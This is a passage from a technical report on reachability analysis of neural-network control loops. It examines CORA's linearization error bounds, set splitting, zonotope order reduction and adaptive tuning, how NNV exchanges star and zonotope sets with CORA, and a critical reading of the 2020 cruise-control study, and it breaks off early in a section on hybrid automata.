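The control now multiplies a function of the state. The second derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $-9.81\sin\theta + u\cos\theta$, which contains the control. There is also a mixed derivative, $\sin\theta$, which appears twice in $J$. If $\gamma_\theta$ and $\gamma_u$ are the entries of $\gamma$ for the angle and the control, the error bound is

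$$\tfrac12 \gamma_\theta^2 \max|-9.81\sin\theta + u\cos\theta| \;+\; \gamma_\theta \gamma_u \max|\sin\theta|.$$

For angles within 0.1 radians of upright and a control of zero, this error bound is 0.005. If the control can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the bound rises to 0.020. Half of that comes from the mixed term, and the other half is the original 0.005, doubled by the wider control range. For such a plant, a loose output set from the network analysis therefore widens the set of states and also makes the linear replacement less accurate for the states already in it.

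The matrix $A$ of the linear plant can also depend on the control at which the tool linearizes. One of Althoff's examples contains the equation $x_2' = \rho x_2^2 u$, where $\rho$ is an uncertain constant. The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to $x_2$ is $2\rho x_2 u$, which is an entry of $A$. Althoff linearizes at $u^* = 2$ and $x_2^* = 1$, so this entry is $4\rho$. The controls in the example range from 1 to 2, and linearizing at their centre, 1.5, would make it $3\rho$.

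The 2008 method combines the set of states with the set of controls as a Cartesian product, which loses the link between them. This does not affect the simple error bound, because $\gamma$ contains only the maximum distance of each coordinate from $z^*$. The sharper bound from 2015 can benefit from a joint set that keeps the link. If the network always pushes against the tilt, the product of the two deviations in the mixed term has a fixed sign, and a calculation with shared generators can use that sign.

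CORA's manual gives two ways to model an unknown but constant quantity, such as a held control. The user can make it a state with zero derivative, as in the extended system, or declare it a constant parameter, which leads to a matrix $A$ with uncertain entries. According to the manual, nobody has yet thoroughly investigated which works better.

### Admissible errors and splitting

The 2008 version of the algorithm goes round the circle in the other direction. Instead of guessing an error, it begins with a limit on how much the error may widen the set. The user chooses an expansion vector $\theta$ with one entry per coordinate, and in a step of length $r$ the error may add at most $\theta r$ on either side. From this limit the tool computes the admissible error

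$$\bar l = \left|(e^{Ar} - I)^{-1} A\right| \theta r,$$

which is close to $\theta$ itself when the step is short. It then enlarges $R_{\text{lin}}$ by $\theta r$ in every direction, bounds the remainder over the enlarged set and compares the result with $\bar l$. If the error is too large in any coordinate, the tool splits the set from which the step started.

The formula for $\bar l$ can admit too large an error because it assumes that the error stays constant during the step and uses the absolute values of the inverse matrix. For the pendulum linearized at 0.5, with $r = 0.02$ and both entries of $\theta$ equal to 0.05, it admits an error of 0.0543 in the velocity equation, which can widen the velocity by 0.00109 when the limit is 0.001. The tool would then have bounded the remainder over a region that is slightly too small. The excess disappears as the step gets shorter. The current procedure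 avoids the problem by computing $\bar R$ directly from the assumed errors.

Splitting works because the error falls with the square of the width. Cutting a zonotope with a hyperplane usually doesn't produce two zonotopes, so Althoff, Stursberg and Buss split a generator instead. To split $g_j$, the tool makes two copies of the zonotope, replaces $g_j$ with $\tfrac12 g_j$ in both, and moves one centre by $\tfrac12 g_j$ and the other by $-\tfrac12 g_j$. Together the copies cover exactly the original set, and their overlap is the zonotope that remains when $g_j$ is removed.

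The overlap can make a split ineffective. The earlier hexagon with generators $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(1,0)$ has area 16. Splitting $(1,0)$ gives two sets of area 12 each, and splitting $(1,1)$ gives two of area 10. In both cases the horizontal radius falls only from 3 to 2.5, so an error that depends on the square of this radius falls by 31%. Halving a box in this direction would reduce that error by 75%.

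A tool can improve the split by first enclosing the zonotope in one with fewer generators, but that enlarges the set. For the hexagon, the extreme case is the interval hull. Its two halves don't overlap and have a horizontal radius of 1.5, but together they have an area of 24.

The 2008 algorithm chooses the generator by trying them all. For each one, it computes the reachable sets of both halves, divides their errors by the admissible error and takes the largest ratio for each half. It then picks the generator with the smallest product of these two ratios. Both the 2008 paper and Althoff's dissertation treat a product below 1 as a sign that both halves meet the limit. But one half can exceed the limit even then, since ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 have a product of 0.75, so the tool still has to check each half separately.

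Every split adds one more set to all later steps. To offset this, the algorithm periodically compares the current sets with earlier ones and drops any that the earlier sets already cover. This is valid if the plant's future depends only on its state. In a sampled loop, the future also depends on the held control and the time left until the next sampling instant, so a tool can't drop a set merely because earlier sets cover the same plant states.

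In the current CORA, cancellation is off unless the user sets an interval for it. The user can also set a maximum error for each coordinate, above which the tool splits, but this maximum is infinite by default. A large error that passes the check therefore loosens the enclosure instead of causing a split.

### The examples from 2008

The main example in the 2008 paper is the Van der Pol oscillator,

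$$x_1' = x_2, \qquad x_2' = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2 - x_1,$$

whose trajectories settle into a closed loop. With steps of 0.02 and $\theta = (0.05, 0.05)$, the analysis took 76 seconds in MATLAB on a 3.7 GHz desktop computer. The algorithm split the set repeatedly, and checked for redundant sets every 100 steps. Some became redundant after 4 and 6 time units. After one round, the reachable set lay entirely inside the starting set. Everything the oscillator does later is therefore a repetition of states that the tool has already enclosed, and the finite computation covers all future time.

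Althoff's dissertation repeats the analysis for two starting sets. In both, $x_2$ lies between 2.25 and 2.35. In the small set, $x_1$ lies between 1.25 and 1.55, and in the large one it lies between 0.8 and 2, a range four times as wide. The large set needed about four times as many partial sets and took 97 seconds instead of 19.

The error bound for this plant is $\gamma_1^2 \max|x_2| + 2\gamma_1\gamma_2 \max|x_1|$. On the small starting set it is 0.076, which exceeds the admissible error of about 0.054, so the algorithm has to split in the first step. On the large set it is 0.97, about 18 times the admissible error.

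The other example is a row of water tanks in which each tank drains into the next. The outflow of a tank is proportional to the square root of its water level. A controller measures the last tank and sets the inflow to the first as a linear function of that level. This is continuous feedback, and the tool can leave it in the differential equation because a linear function has no second derivatives. The analysis covered 400 time units in steps of 4, with a disturbance of up to 0.005 on the inflow. The paper gives these computation times in seconds:

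| Number of tanks | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known outflow constants | 18.1 | 64.9 | 170 | 367 | 704 |
| Uncertain outflow constants | 26.3 | 82.6 | 201 | 417 | 796 |

With known constants, the analysis takes 39 times as long for five times as many tanks. This growth is steep, but much slower than the exponential growth of a method with fixed regions.

The steps are 200 times as long as for the oscillator, and the error limit, 0.001 per tank, is 50 times as strict. Both are possible because the square root is nearly linear at these water levels. If two neighbouring tanks have levels between 1.8 and 2.2, the error bound for the lower tank is about 0.0003. The nonlinearity is even weaker in the nonlinear version of the cruise control example. Over the leading car's whole range of starting speeds, linearizing the air drag adds an error of at most 0.0025 m/s³ to the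 rate at which the car's acceleration changes.

Althoff, Stursberg and Buss likewise report that their method performs well on mildly nonlinear plants. They warn that their implementation may get stuck on highly nonlinear ones, such as chaotic systems, because of numerical problems.

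## Which settings govern the error of the plant step?

CORA's enclosure of a nonlinear plant contains four kinds of error, and different settings control them. The integration step, `timeStep`, affects all four, but changing it reduces some and increases others.

| Source of error | Other CORA settings | Effect of halving the integration step |
|---|---|---|
| Linearization remainder | `tensorOrder`, `maxError` | The total over a control period falls, but only to a limit that depends on the width of the set |
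| Cutting off the series for $e^{Ar}$ after order $p$ | `taylorTerms` | The total falls by a factor of about $2^p$ |
| Enlargement that covers the time within a step | none | Falls to about a quarter |
| Order reduction, which limits the number of generators | `zonotopeOrder`, `reductionTechnique` | Twice as many reductions, so the total can grow |

The error from truncating the series is the easiest to reduce. For the pendulum linearized at 0.5 radians, $\|A\|$ is 8.61. With steps of 0.05 seconds and four terms, the error in each entry of $e^{Ar}$ is at most 0.00013. With six terms it is below 0.000001, and the two extra terms require only a few multiplications of small matrices.

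The enlargement allows for curved trajectories. Without torque, the pendulum accelerates at about 4.7 rad/s² at this angle, so it deviates from a straight line by up to 0.0015 radians in 0.05 seconds and up to 0.0004 radians in half that time. Unlike with a linear plant, the enlargement also affects later steps, because CORA bounds the linearization remainder over the time-interval set.

### Why shorter steps stop helping

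Suppose the pendulum swings at 1 radian per second, the control period is 0.1 seconds, and every integration step starts with angles between 0.4 and 0.6. The table gives the simple bound on the remainder and the resulting error in the velocity at the end of the period, ignoring any growth of the set.

| Integration step (s) | Steps per period | Remainder bound (rad/s²) | Velocity error, either way (rad/s) |
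|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.0071 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.046 | 0.0046 |
| 0.025 | 4 | 0.036 | 0.0036 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.031 | 0.0031 |
| Limit | – | 0.028 | 0.0028 |

Shorter steps help at first because the pendulum moves less during each one, so the remainder has to cover a smaller range of angles. But that range is always at least as wide as the set, so shortening the steps from 0.01 seconds toward zero removes only another 10% of the error. Halving the width of the set would reduce the error that remains in that limit to less than a quarter of its value.

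Wetzlinger and colleagues derive this behaviour in general. For a set of width $d$, the error that one step of length $r$ adds has the form

$$r\left[\,O(r^{q_t}) + O(d^{\,q_s})\right],$$

where $q_t$ and $q_s$ are whole numbers that depend on the plant and the method. The total over a fixed time is at most a constant times the largest such error divided by $r$. The factor $r$ in front cancels, and as the step shrinks, the first term can vanish but the second remains. An ordinary numerical solver follows a single state, so $d$ is zero and its error does vanish.

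CORA splits a set into narrower ones when the error exceeds `maxError`. NNV's documentation shows four Taylor terms, a zonotope order of 20 and a maximum error of 0.001 as example settings next to the same pendulum equations. Under the simple bound, a set centred at 0.5 radians meets that error limit only if its angles lie within about 0.02 radians of the centre. A set from 0.4 to 0.6 radians would need three rounds of halving, giving eight pieces, even if a single generator accounts for its whole width in angle.

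### What tensor order 3 adds

The setting `tensorOrder` determines where the Taylor expansion stops. Order 2 is the linear replacement with its remainder of second derivatives. At order 3, CORA also keeps the quadratic term and bounds a remainder that contains third derivatives. With $\delta = z - z^*$, the expansion is

$$f_i(z) = f_i(z^*) + \nabla f_i(z^*)^T\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^T J_i(z^*)\,\delta + \tfrac16 \sum_{j,k,l} \frac{\partial^3 f_i(\xi)}{\partial z_j\,\partial z_k\,\partial z_l}\,\delta_j\delta_k\delta_l.$$

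The second derivatives are now fixed numbers, because the tool evaluates them at $z^*$. Only the third derivatives depend on the unknown point $\xi$.

For the pendulum with angles between 0.4 and 0.6, $\delta_1 = 0.1\beta$ with $\beta$ between −1 and 1.

1. The second derivative at 0.5 is $9.81\sin 0.5 = 4.70$, so the quadratic term is $0.0235\beta^2$, which lies between 0 and 0.0235.
2. The third derivative is $9.81\cos\xi$, which is at most 9.04 on this range. The cubic remainder is therefore at most $\tfrac16 \times 0.001 \times 9.04 = 0.0015$ either way.
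3. The total lies between −0.0015 and 0.0250.

This interval's half-width is 0.013, compared with 0.028 for the simple bound and 0.0125 for the true error. The interval's midpoint, 0.012, is a known shift that moves the reachable set without widening it.

With angles between 0.3 and 0.7, the half-width is 0.060, again about half of the simple bound of 0.126. The improvement is limited, because the half-width still grows by a factor of about 4.5 when the width of the angle range doubles. Most of the half-width comes from the quadratic term; the cubic remainder alone would grow about eightfold, but from a much smaller value. The linearization algorithm adds the quadratic term as an independent set, whereas CORA's `poly` algorithm keeps the relation between that term and the state. Althoff and colleagues recommend `poly` in their manual for strongly nonlinear plants, in combination with polynomial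 zonotopes.

Tensor order 3 also requires more computation. A plant with six states and one control has $6 \times 7^2 = 294$ second derivatives and $6 \times 7^3 = 2{,}058$ third derivatives, although many are equal or zero. The tool must then enclose the image of a zonotope under a quadratic function. The 2015 report by Althoff and colleagues does this by keeping the generators, as in its sharper second-order bound. Half of the coefficient of each square $\beta_j^2$ goes to the centre and half becomes a new generator. Each product $\beta_j\beta_k$ becomes a generator with its own factor.

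For a zonotope with $p$ generators, this gives up to $\binom{p+2}{2} - 1$ generators, which is where the earlier figure of 230 for $p = 20$ comes from. Enclosing the cubic term in the same way gives up to 1,580. CORA therefore simplifies the set to the order in `errorOrder` before computing the error. This loses some of the accuracy that the higher-order expansion was meant to provide.

### Order reduction

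Every integration step adds generators to the zonotope through Minkowski sums. If each step added only a box of errors (two generators for the pendulum), 50 control periods of ten steps each would add 1,000 generators. The image of such a set under a quadratic function could have about 500,000. CORA limits this growth by capping the zonotope's order, which is the number of generators divided by the number of dimensions. With a maximum order of 20, a two-dimensional zonotope can have at most 40 generators.

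The default method, `girard`, keeps some generators and encloses the rest in a box. It tends to box generators that are short or nearly parallel to an axis. Suppose the limit is order 2 and a set in the plane has the generators $(10,10)$, $(10,-10)$, $(2,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1,-1)$. The method keeps the first two and replaces the other three with $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$. This increases the set's area by 22%, from 1,236 to 1,504.

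The interval hull stays the same, with a half-width of 24 in both coordinates, so the bounds on each coordinate show no loss until the plant moves. For the cart with $x'' = u$ and a step of one second, the generator $(1,-1)$ links a position further ahead with a lower speed. One step maps it to $(0,-1)$, because the lower speed exactly cancels the lead. If the tool has boxed it into $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, these map to $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the position is uncertain by ±2 instead of 0. Boxing $(1,1)$ would not widen the bounds in this step.

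Other methods absorb surplus generators by lengthening the ones they keep. In the example above, $(2,1)$ equals 0.15 times $(10,10)$ plus 0.05 times $(10,-10)$. Absorbing all three small generators lengthens the first large one by 30% and the second by 20%. This replaces the five generators with two, $(13,13)$ and $(12,-12)$, and gives an area of 1,248, only 1% more than the original. It works well because the two large generators are perpendicular. If they were $(10,10)$ and $(10,9)$, absorbing $(1,-1)$ alone would make both about three times as long.

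*RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) chooses between boxing and absorption separately for each generator. It uses the linear map of the next step to estimate how much each option would widen the set after that step. The reduced set contains the original whichever option is chosen, so a poor estimate affects only tightness.

Krsmanović and colleagues tested RAZeR in CORA on eleven nonlinear scenarios with orders of 3, 5, 10 and 20. It gave tighter final sets than four established methods in almost all cases, and took on average 10% longer than the best of them. It did worse on two groups of benchmarks, ROBE and JET, which they attribute to inaccurate predictions of the next map. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026) had already described a way to select reduction methods by anticipating later reductions, for monitors that check a single running system. In many scenarios, RAZeR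 matched or beat versions of that approach adapted to reachability analysis, and was on average five times as fast as the quickest of them.

### Automatic tuning

Order reduction gives the user a reason not to make steps too short, since every step brings another reduction. The best step length therefore depends on the plant, the set and the other settings, and it changes during the run. CORA's `lin-adaptive` and `poly-adaptive` algorithms, which use the work of Wetzlinger and colleagues, choose all of these settings themselves:

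- **Taylor terms:** the algorithm stops extending the series when another term would contribute almost nothing.
- **Tensor order:** for linearization, it uses order 2 only if order 3 would leave at least 90% of the error in every coordinate. It repeats this comparison only when the size of the error has changed enough.
- **Zonotope order:** it boxes as many generators as it can while an estimate of the added distance stays within a fixed fraction of the diagonal of the interval hull. For linearization, this fraction is 0.05%.
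- **Integration step:** it looks a short time ahead and picks the step that gives the smallest estimated set at the end.

The estimate for the integration step reduces each set to a single radius $s$. If $a$ is the factor by which the linearized plant scales the set in one step, $\epsilon$ the radius of the linearization error and $q$ the fraction allowed for order reduction, then

$$s_{j+1} = (1 + 2q)(a\,s_j + \epsilon).$$

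Shortening the steps reduces $\epsilon$ but applies the factor $1 + 2q$ more often. With $q = 0.0005$, this factor alone enlarges the estimated set by about 11% over 100 steps and makes it 2.7 times as large over 1,000 steps.

The estimate is rough because it takes $a$ from the determinant of the matrix exponential, which measures the change in volume. A plant that stretches the set in one direction and compresses it equally in another has $a = 1$, although the set becomes longer. A poor estimate can lead to a poor step length, but not to an unsound enclosure, because the tool still computes and checks the error for the step it chooses.

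Wetzlinger and colleagues compared their algorithm with CORA runs that experts had tuned by hand for ARCH-COMP. The PRDE20 benchmark models an algal bloom, with uncertainty in the starting state, a parameter or both. The LALO20 benchmark models enzyme activity, with starting sets of three sizes. They measured the volume of the final interval hull for PRDE20 and its width in one coordinate for LALO20.

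| Benchmark | Time, adaptive | Time, hand-tuned | Size, adaptive | Size, hand-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDE20, uncertain state | 10.8 s | 16 s | 7.8 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| PRDE20, uncertain parameter | 12.4 s | 28 s | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻²³ |
| PRDE20, both | 18.6 s | 28 s | 8.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻²³ |
| LALO20, small set | 3.9 s | 1.9 s | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| LALO20, medium set | 7.8 s | 8.4 s | 0.049 | 0.035 |
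| LALO20, large set | 91 s | 38 s | 0.068 | 0.116 |

The adaptive algorithm gave tighter results in four of the six cases and was faster in four, though not the same four. Its main advantage is that it needs one run, while tuning by hand takes many. In the first PRDE20 case, it shortened the step to 0.012 seconds during a sharp turn and lengthened it to 0.4 seconds afterwards. JuliaReach did better on the large LALO20 set, where it took 1.4 seconds and returned a width of 0.033.

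Tuning can't remove the error that comes from the width of the set. On the Van der Pol oscillator, the adaptive linearization algorithm took 5.5 seconds, and its final set was five times as wide as the range of 1,000 simulations in the worst coordinate. The adaptive polynomial algorithm took 26 seconds and reduced this ratio to 1.5. The polynomial algorithm computed tighter sets on all nine continuous-time benchmarks that Wetzlinger and colleagues ran with both algorithms, but took 2.4 to 6 times as long.

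None of these benchmarks includes a neural network. In a sampled loop, an integration step can't usefully extend past the next sampling instant, so with a control period of 0.05 seconds, the algorithm could lengthen its steps far less than it could in the PRDE20 run.

For linear plants, Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and Althoff (2020), in *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems*, tune the parameters to an accuracy set by the user. They verified their chosen benchmarks faster this way than with manually tuned parameters. Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, use no accuracy target and take the longest step that still proves safety. If the enclosure touches the unsafe states, their algorithm goes back one step and tries a shorter one. Each candidate step length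 is twice the next shorter one, so the algorithm can square a known matrix exponential instead of computing a new one.

Going back one step is enough for a linear plant because the enlargement within a step doesn't carry over to the next. When CORA analyzes a nonlinear plant, the linearization error from an earlier long step remains in every later set, so a similar algorithm might have to go back much further.

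## How does NNV pass sets between the network and CORA?

For nonlinear plants, NNV leaves the plant step and most of its settings to CORA. NNV represents sets as stars and CORA's linearization uses zonotopes, so every control period needs a conversion in each direction. In NNV, the class `NonLinearODE` holds the plant and wraps CORA's class `nonlinearSys`, and the class `NonlinearNNCS` connects the plant to a network and runs the loop.

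### One control period

The cruise control tutorial in NNV's documentation creates its plant with `NonLinearODE(6, 1, @dynamicsACC, reachStep, controlPeriod, output_mat)`. The plant has six states and one control, and `dynamicsACC` contains its differential equation. The integration step `reachStep` is 0.01 seconds and `controlPeriod` is 0.1 seconds. One period then runs as follows:

1. NNV multiplies the star of states by the output matrix. This gives a star of gaps, relative speeds and follower speeds.
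2. It passes this star through the network, along with two fixed reference values: a target speed of 30 m/s and a time gap of 1.4 seconds. The `approx-star` method returns one star of possible acceleration commands.
3. It converts the states and the commands to zonotopes.
4. CORA advances the plant by ten integration steps.
5. NNV converts the result back to stars. The set at the end of the period is the starting set for the next one.

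The user supplies a star and gets stars back, but NNV's documentation describes the plant analysis in between as zonotope-based. This implies that NNV converts the star to a zonotope before the analysis and converts the results back to stars afterward, though the documentation doesn't spell out either conversion.

The output map in point 1 adds no error, because a linear map of a star is exact and keeps the star's coefficients, but the result depends on the user's matrix. In the tutorial, the first row of this matrix is $(-1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$. If the state has the order the tutorial lists, with the leading car first, this row computes the negative of the gap. The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart, so the network would receive a gap between −100 and −79 metres. The tutorial's safety check uses the same row and flags any gap below 10 metres, so it would flag the starting set. The reachability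 analysis can't detect such a mistake, because the computed sets are correct for the loop the user defined.

### From a constrained star to a zonotope

Converting a zonotope to a star and back loses nothing, but the network analysis adds constraints that a zonotope can't represent.

Suppose a controller has two outputs, a throttle $\mathrm{ReLU}(e)$ and a brake $\mathrm{ReLU}(-e)$, where $e$ is a speed error between −1 and 1. It never uses both pedals at once, so the possible outputs form two line segments, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$. The approximate star method encloses them in a triangle:

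$$\text{throttle} \ge 0, \qquad \text{brake} \ge 0, \qquad \text{throttle} + \text{brake} \le 1.$$

The triangle has an area of one half. Zonotopes are symmetric about their centre, so any zonotope that contains a triangle has at least twice the triangle's area. No zonotope enclosure can therefore have a smaller area than the unit square. But the square contains the point $(1,1)$, which means full throttle with full brake, so CORA has to include everything the plant would do under that command.

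A tool can compute such an enclosure in two simple ways. It can keep the star's basis vectors and replace the constraints with a separate range for each coefficient, or it can take the interval hull. Both methods give the unit square here. For states, the results can differ a lot, because the basis vectors preserve dependencies between coordinates, which the interval hull discards. NNV's documentation doesn't specify which method the tool uses.

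When the network has a single output, as in the cruise example, the control set is an interval. A zonotope can represent any interval exactly, so the conversion adds no commands to the set, but it discards the coefficients that connect each command to the state that produced it.

### Separate sets, and probably a varying control

NNV almost certainly passes the state and control to CORA as separate sets. The constructor declares six states and one control, whereas a joint set would need a plant with seven states. Schilling and colleagues also observe that NNV loses dependencies when it switches between set types.

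NNV's documentation doesn't specify whether CORA treats the control as constant during the period. CORA's manual recommends modelling an unknown constant as an extra state or a parameter, which suggests that an ordinary input may vary over time. NNV declares the control as an ordinary input, so the analysis probably covers every signal with values in the control set. This is sound for the sampled loop, but looser than necessary.

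The cart that brakes with $u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ illustrates the drawbacks of each choice. Its position and velocity each start between −1 and 1, and the control period is one second.

| What the analysis assumes | Area of the next set |
|---|---|
| One star that links control and state | 5.5 |
| Separate sets, constant control | 7 |
| Separate sets, varying control | 7.17 |
| Interval hull of either of the last two | 13.5 |

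Separating the sets adds 1.5 to the area, while varying control adds 0.17. With a period of 0.1 seconds, varying control would add less than 0.0002. CORA's result would be slightly larger than 7.17, because the set with that area has a partly curved boundary and a zonotope has straight edges.

If NNV converts the states through their interval hull, the last row applies, and the next period would start from a set almost twice as large. So the undocumented choice of conversion can matter much more than whether the control varies.

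### The sets that CORA returns

When NNV turns CORA's zonotope back into a star, some of the coefficients represent linearization errors or the boxes that order reduction creates, rather than the starting states. NNV therefore can't trace an unsafe point in the final set back to a starting state, although it can in the exact scheme for linear plants. This is one reason NNV has to look for counterexamples by simulation when the plant is nonlinear.

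NNV's documentation doesn't specify whether the tool returns CORA's time-point sets or its time-interval sets. Only the time-interval sets can prove safety at every moment.

If NNV started the next period from the last time-interval set instead of the time-point set, the result would still be sound but looser. A car at 30 m/s travels 0.3 metres in an integration step of 0.01 seconds, so each hand-over would add 0.3 metres to the range of its position, or about 15 metres over 50 periods.

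The documentation is also unclear about the step length. NNV's tutorial on neural ODEs sets `reachStep` to 0.01 seconds and a separate CORA option, `timeStep`, to 0.05 seconds, with a comment that `timeStep` can be coarser. The cruise control tutorial sets only `reachStep`. Anyone who sets both should check which one CORA uses.

### Several output stars

With `approx-star`, one input star gives one output star, so each period needs one CORA run. An exact network analysis can return several output stars. The tool can then run CORA once for each star or merge the stars first.

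Running the plant separately for each star can give a tighter result. In the cart example, the exact method returns one star for braking and one for coasting. Suppose the tool runs the plant once for each star, with a constant control but without the link between control and state. The braking run starts from positions between 0 and 1 and gives a set of area 4. The coasting run starts from positions between −1 and 0 and gives a set of area 2. Together the two sets cover an area of 6, compared with 7 for a single run.

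This helps only if each run starts from the states that belong to its output star. If the braking run started from all positions between −1 and 1, its result alone would have an area of 7. In the cart example, the two groups of states are boxes, which convert to zonotopes exactly. In general, the groups are constrained stars, and converting them to zonotopes enlarges them, which makes them overlap.

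NNV stores an array of stars for each time step, so a step can hold several sets. The plant analysis can also produce several sets, because CORA splits a set when the linearization error exceeds `maxError`. The documentation doesn't describe how `NonlinearNNCS` pairs output stars with state sets. Tran and colleagues write that their over-approximate method keeps only the interval hull of all reachable sets at each time step. They describe this for the linear plant, but they also used the over-approximate method for the nonlinear one. If it works the same way there, the relationship between position and speed is lost after every period.

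### The cruise control study of 2020

Tran and colleagues tested this coupling on the cruise control problem over 50 control periods. They analysed both the discretized linear plant without drag and the continuous nonlinear plant, whose drag term they call friction. They divided the leading car's starting speeds into six ranges and, as Tran and colleagues report, got these results with the approximate star method:

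| Starting speed of leading car (m/s) | Linear plant | Time (s) | Nonlinear plant | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 30 | Safe | 9.60 | Unsafe | 346.62 |
| 28 to 29 | Safe | 9.45 | Unsafe | 277.50 |
| 27 to 28 | Safe | 9.82 | Unsafe | 289.70 |
| 26 to 27 | Unsafe | 17.80 | Unsafe | 315.60 |
| 25 to 26 | Unsafe | 19.24 | Unsafe | 305.56 |
| 24 to 25 | Unsafe | 18.12 | Unsafe | 372.00 |

The nonlinear analysis took 22.7 times as long overall, or about 6.4 seconds per control period. For the linear plant, analyzing the unsafe ranges took 8 to 10 seconds longer than analyzing the safe ones, probably because NNV ran simulations to find counterexamples.

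Tran and colleagues call the results for the nonlinear model surprising. They trained the network on the linear model and conclude that a small friction term makes the controller much less safe. They see this as a general problem for controllers trained in simulation, since a simulated plant never matches the real one exactly.

But the friction seems too weak to explain the results. Over five seconds, it reduces the distance the leading car travels by at most 0.46 metres. It also slows the follower, which makes the loop safer. So if the network gave the same commands in both models, friction would reduce the safety margin by less than half a metre.

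The starting speed has a much larger effect. A leading car that starts at 29 m/s gets 10 metres further in five seconds than one that starts at 27 m/s. Even with friction, it gets at least 9.5 metres further than a frictionless car that starts at 27 m/s, a case the linear analysis proved safe. For the 29 to 30 range to be unsafe, the follower would have to use up almost all of this extra distance by braking less. A network can react strongly to small changes in its input, so this isn't impossible, but the study gives no evidence of it.

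The linear analysis checks safety only every 0.1 seconds, but this doesn't explain the difference either. If accelerations and commands stay between −5 and 5 m/s², the margin can drop by at most 3.5 centimetres between two checks.

Over-approximation could easily have made the computed sets overlap the unsafe states. Linearization is an unlikely cause, since an error of 0.0025 m/s³ moves a car by only 1.3 centimetres in five seconds. The lost link between state and control is a more likely cause. Suppose the network's commands span ±0.5 m/s² in each period, and the plant analysis can combine any of them with any state. After five seconds, this alone widens the range of the follower's position by 5.1 metres in either direction, and that of its speed by 2.25 m/s. The safety margin, which includes 1.4 times the speed, then varies by 8.3 metres either way, which is more than the 6.3 metres the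 cars have to spare in the worst starting state.

However, a loose enclosure should lead to "unknown", because NNV reports "unsafe" only when a simulation violates the requirement. So either the simulations found violations in all six ranges, or the table uses "unsafe" for any range where the enclosure overlapped the unsafe states. The table has no "unknown" entries, which fits both readings. Real violations could also come from an unintended difference between the two set-ups, such as a wrong sign in the output matrix.

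The paper shows no violating trajectory for the nonlinear plant, but NNV's README, *Matlab Toolbox for Neural Network Verification*, links to a runnable copy of the 2020 version. Someone could use it to find a counterexample in the 29 to 30 range, then simulate that counterexample again with friction set to zero. If the violation remained, friction would not be the cause. Without such a test, the six "unsafe" verdicts are weak evidence that friction makes this controller dangerous.

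Later results on the benchmark can't replace this test because they use other conditions. In the current tutorial, the cars start 79 to 100 metres apart, compared with 59 to 62 metres in 2020. The tutorial also checks only that the gap is at least 10 metres, while the 2020 requirement is 52 metres at a speed of 30 m/s. Competition versions use different starting conditions too, and in the 2026 version the leading car brakes with a command of −2 m/s² instead of −5 m/s².

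### NNV 2.0 and later versions

The coupling seems to have changed little since 2020. In the feature table by Tumlin and colleagues, NNV 2.0 added only one plant type in 2023, the hybrid automaton, which can switch between several differential equations, and NNV3 added none. NNV's summary of version 3.0 lists new features for video, graph networks, fairness and uncertain weights, but no change to how the tool exchanges sets with CORA.

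NNV 2.0 added a second use for `NonLinearODE` by supporting neural ODEs, which contain a differential equation as a layer. The tutorial builds such a layer from this class with CORA's linearization algorithm and runs it for 10 seconds without a controller. The set is therefore converted only when it enters and leaves the layer, rather than every 0.1 seconds, and there is no link between state and control that the conversions could lose.

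NNV3 also has a probabilistic mode that could in principle replace the network step in a control loop. It samples the network's outputs and returns an ordinary star, which NNV could pass to CORA. In the experiment by Tumlin and colleagues, the star contains the output for a randomly drawn input with at least 99.9% probability, and this guarantee holds with at least 99.9% confidence.

In a loop with 50 control periods, a 0.1% chance of a miss in each could add up to 5%. The guarantee also assumes that the inputs follow the distribution the tool sampled from. The states in a control loop follow whatever distribution the plant and the network produce, so the guarantee wouldn't apply to them without a further argument. Tumlin and colleagues tested this mode on an object detector, and none of their experiments includes a closed control loop.

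## What happens when the plant changes mode between sampling instants?

Some plants switch from one differential equation to another, for example when a gearbox shifts, a valve closes or a robot's foot touches the ground. If this happens between two sampling instants, the network has no information about the switch until the next instant. Until then, the plant runs in its new mode under a control that the network computed for the old one.

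### Hybrid automata

A hybrid automaton models such a plant as a list of modes with rules for moving between them. In CORA's manual, Althoff and colleagues define each mode by three things:

- a flow, which is the differential equation the plant follows in this mode
- an invariant, which is the region where that equation is valid
- a list of transitions, each with a guard (the states in which the plant can leave the mode), a reset (a function that gives the state just after the jump) and a target mode

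The example is a bouncing ball with height $s$ and velocity $v$. It has a single mode with the flow $s' = v$, $v' = -9.81$ and the invariant $s \ge 0$. The guard is $s = 0$ with $v \le 0$. The reset keeps the height, replaces $v$ with $-0.75v$ and returns the ball to the same mode. A ball dropped from 1 metre hits the ground after 0.45 seconds at 4.43 m/s and leaves it at 3.32 m/s.

A plant may take a transition whenever its state is in the guard, and must take it if the state would otherwise leave the invariant. A bouncing ball, for example, has to bounce as soon as it reaches the ground. The thermostat in *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems* (Jiang, 2023), a master's thesis from RWTH Aachen, has more freedom. Its heater may switch off once the room reaches 22°C and must do so before the room gets warmer than 23°C, so an analysis has to cover every switching temperature from 22°C to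 23°C.

Under a zero-order hold, a jump changes the mode and perhaps the state, but not the control. In the extended system, every mode therefore has the equation $u' = 0$ and every reset leaves $u$ unchanged.

### A cart with two speeds

Suppose a cart moves onto rougher ground at $x = 1$:

$$x' = 1 + u \;\text{ for } x < 1, \qquad x' = 0.5 + u \;\text{ for } x \ge 1.$$

The control period is 0.2 seconds, the cart starts between 0.90 and 0.95, and the network commands $u = 0$. The cart reaches the rough ground after $1 - x(0)$ seconds, which is between 0.05 and 0.10. It spends the rest of the period at half speed, so it ends at

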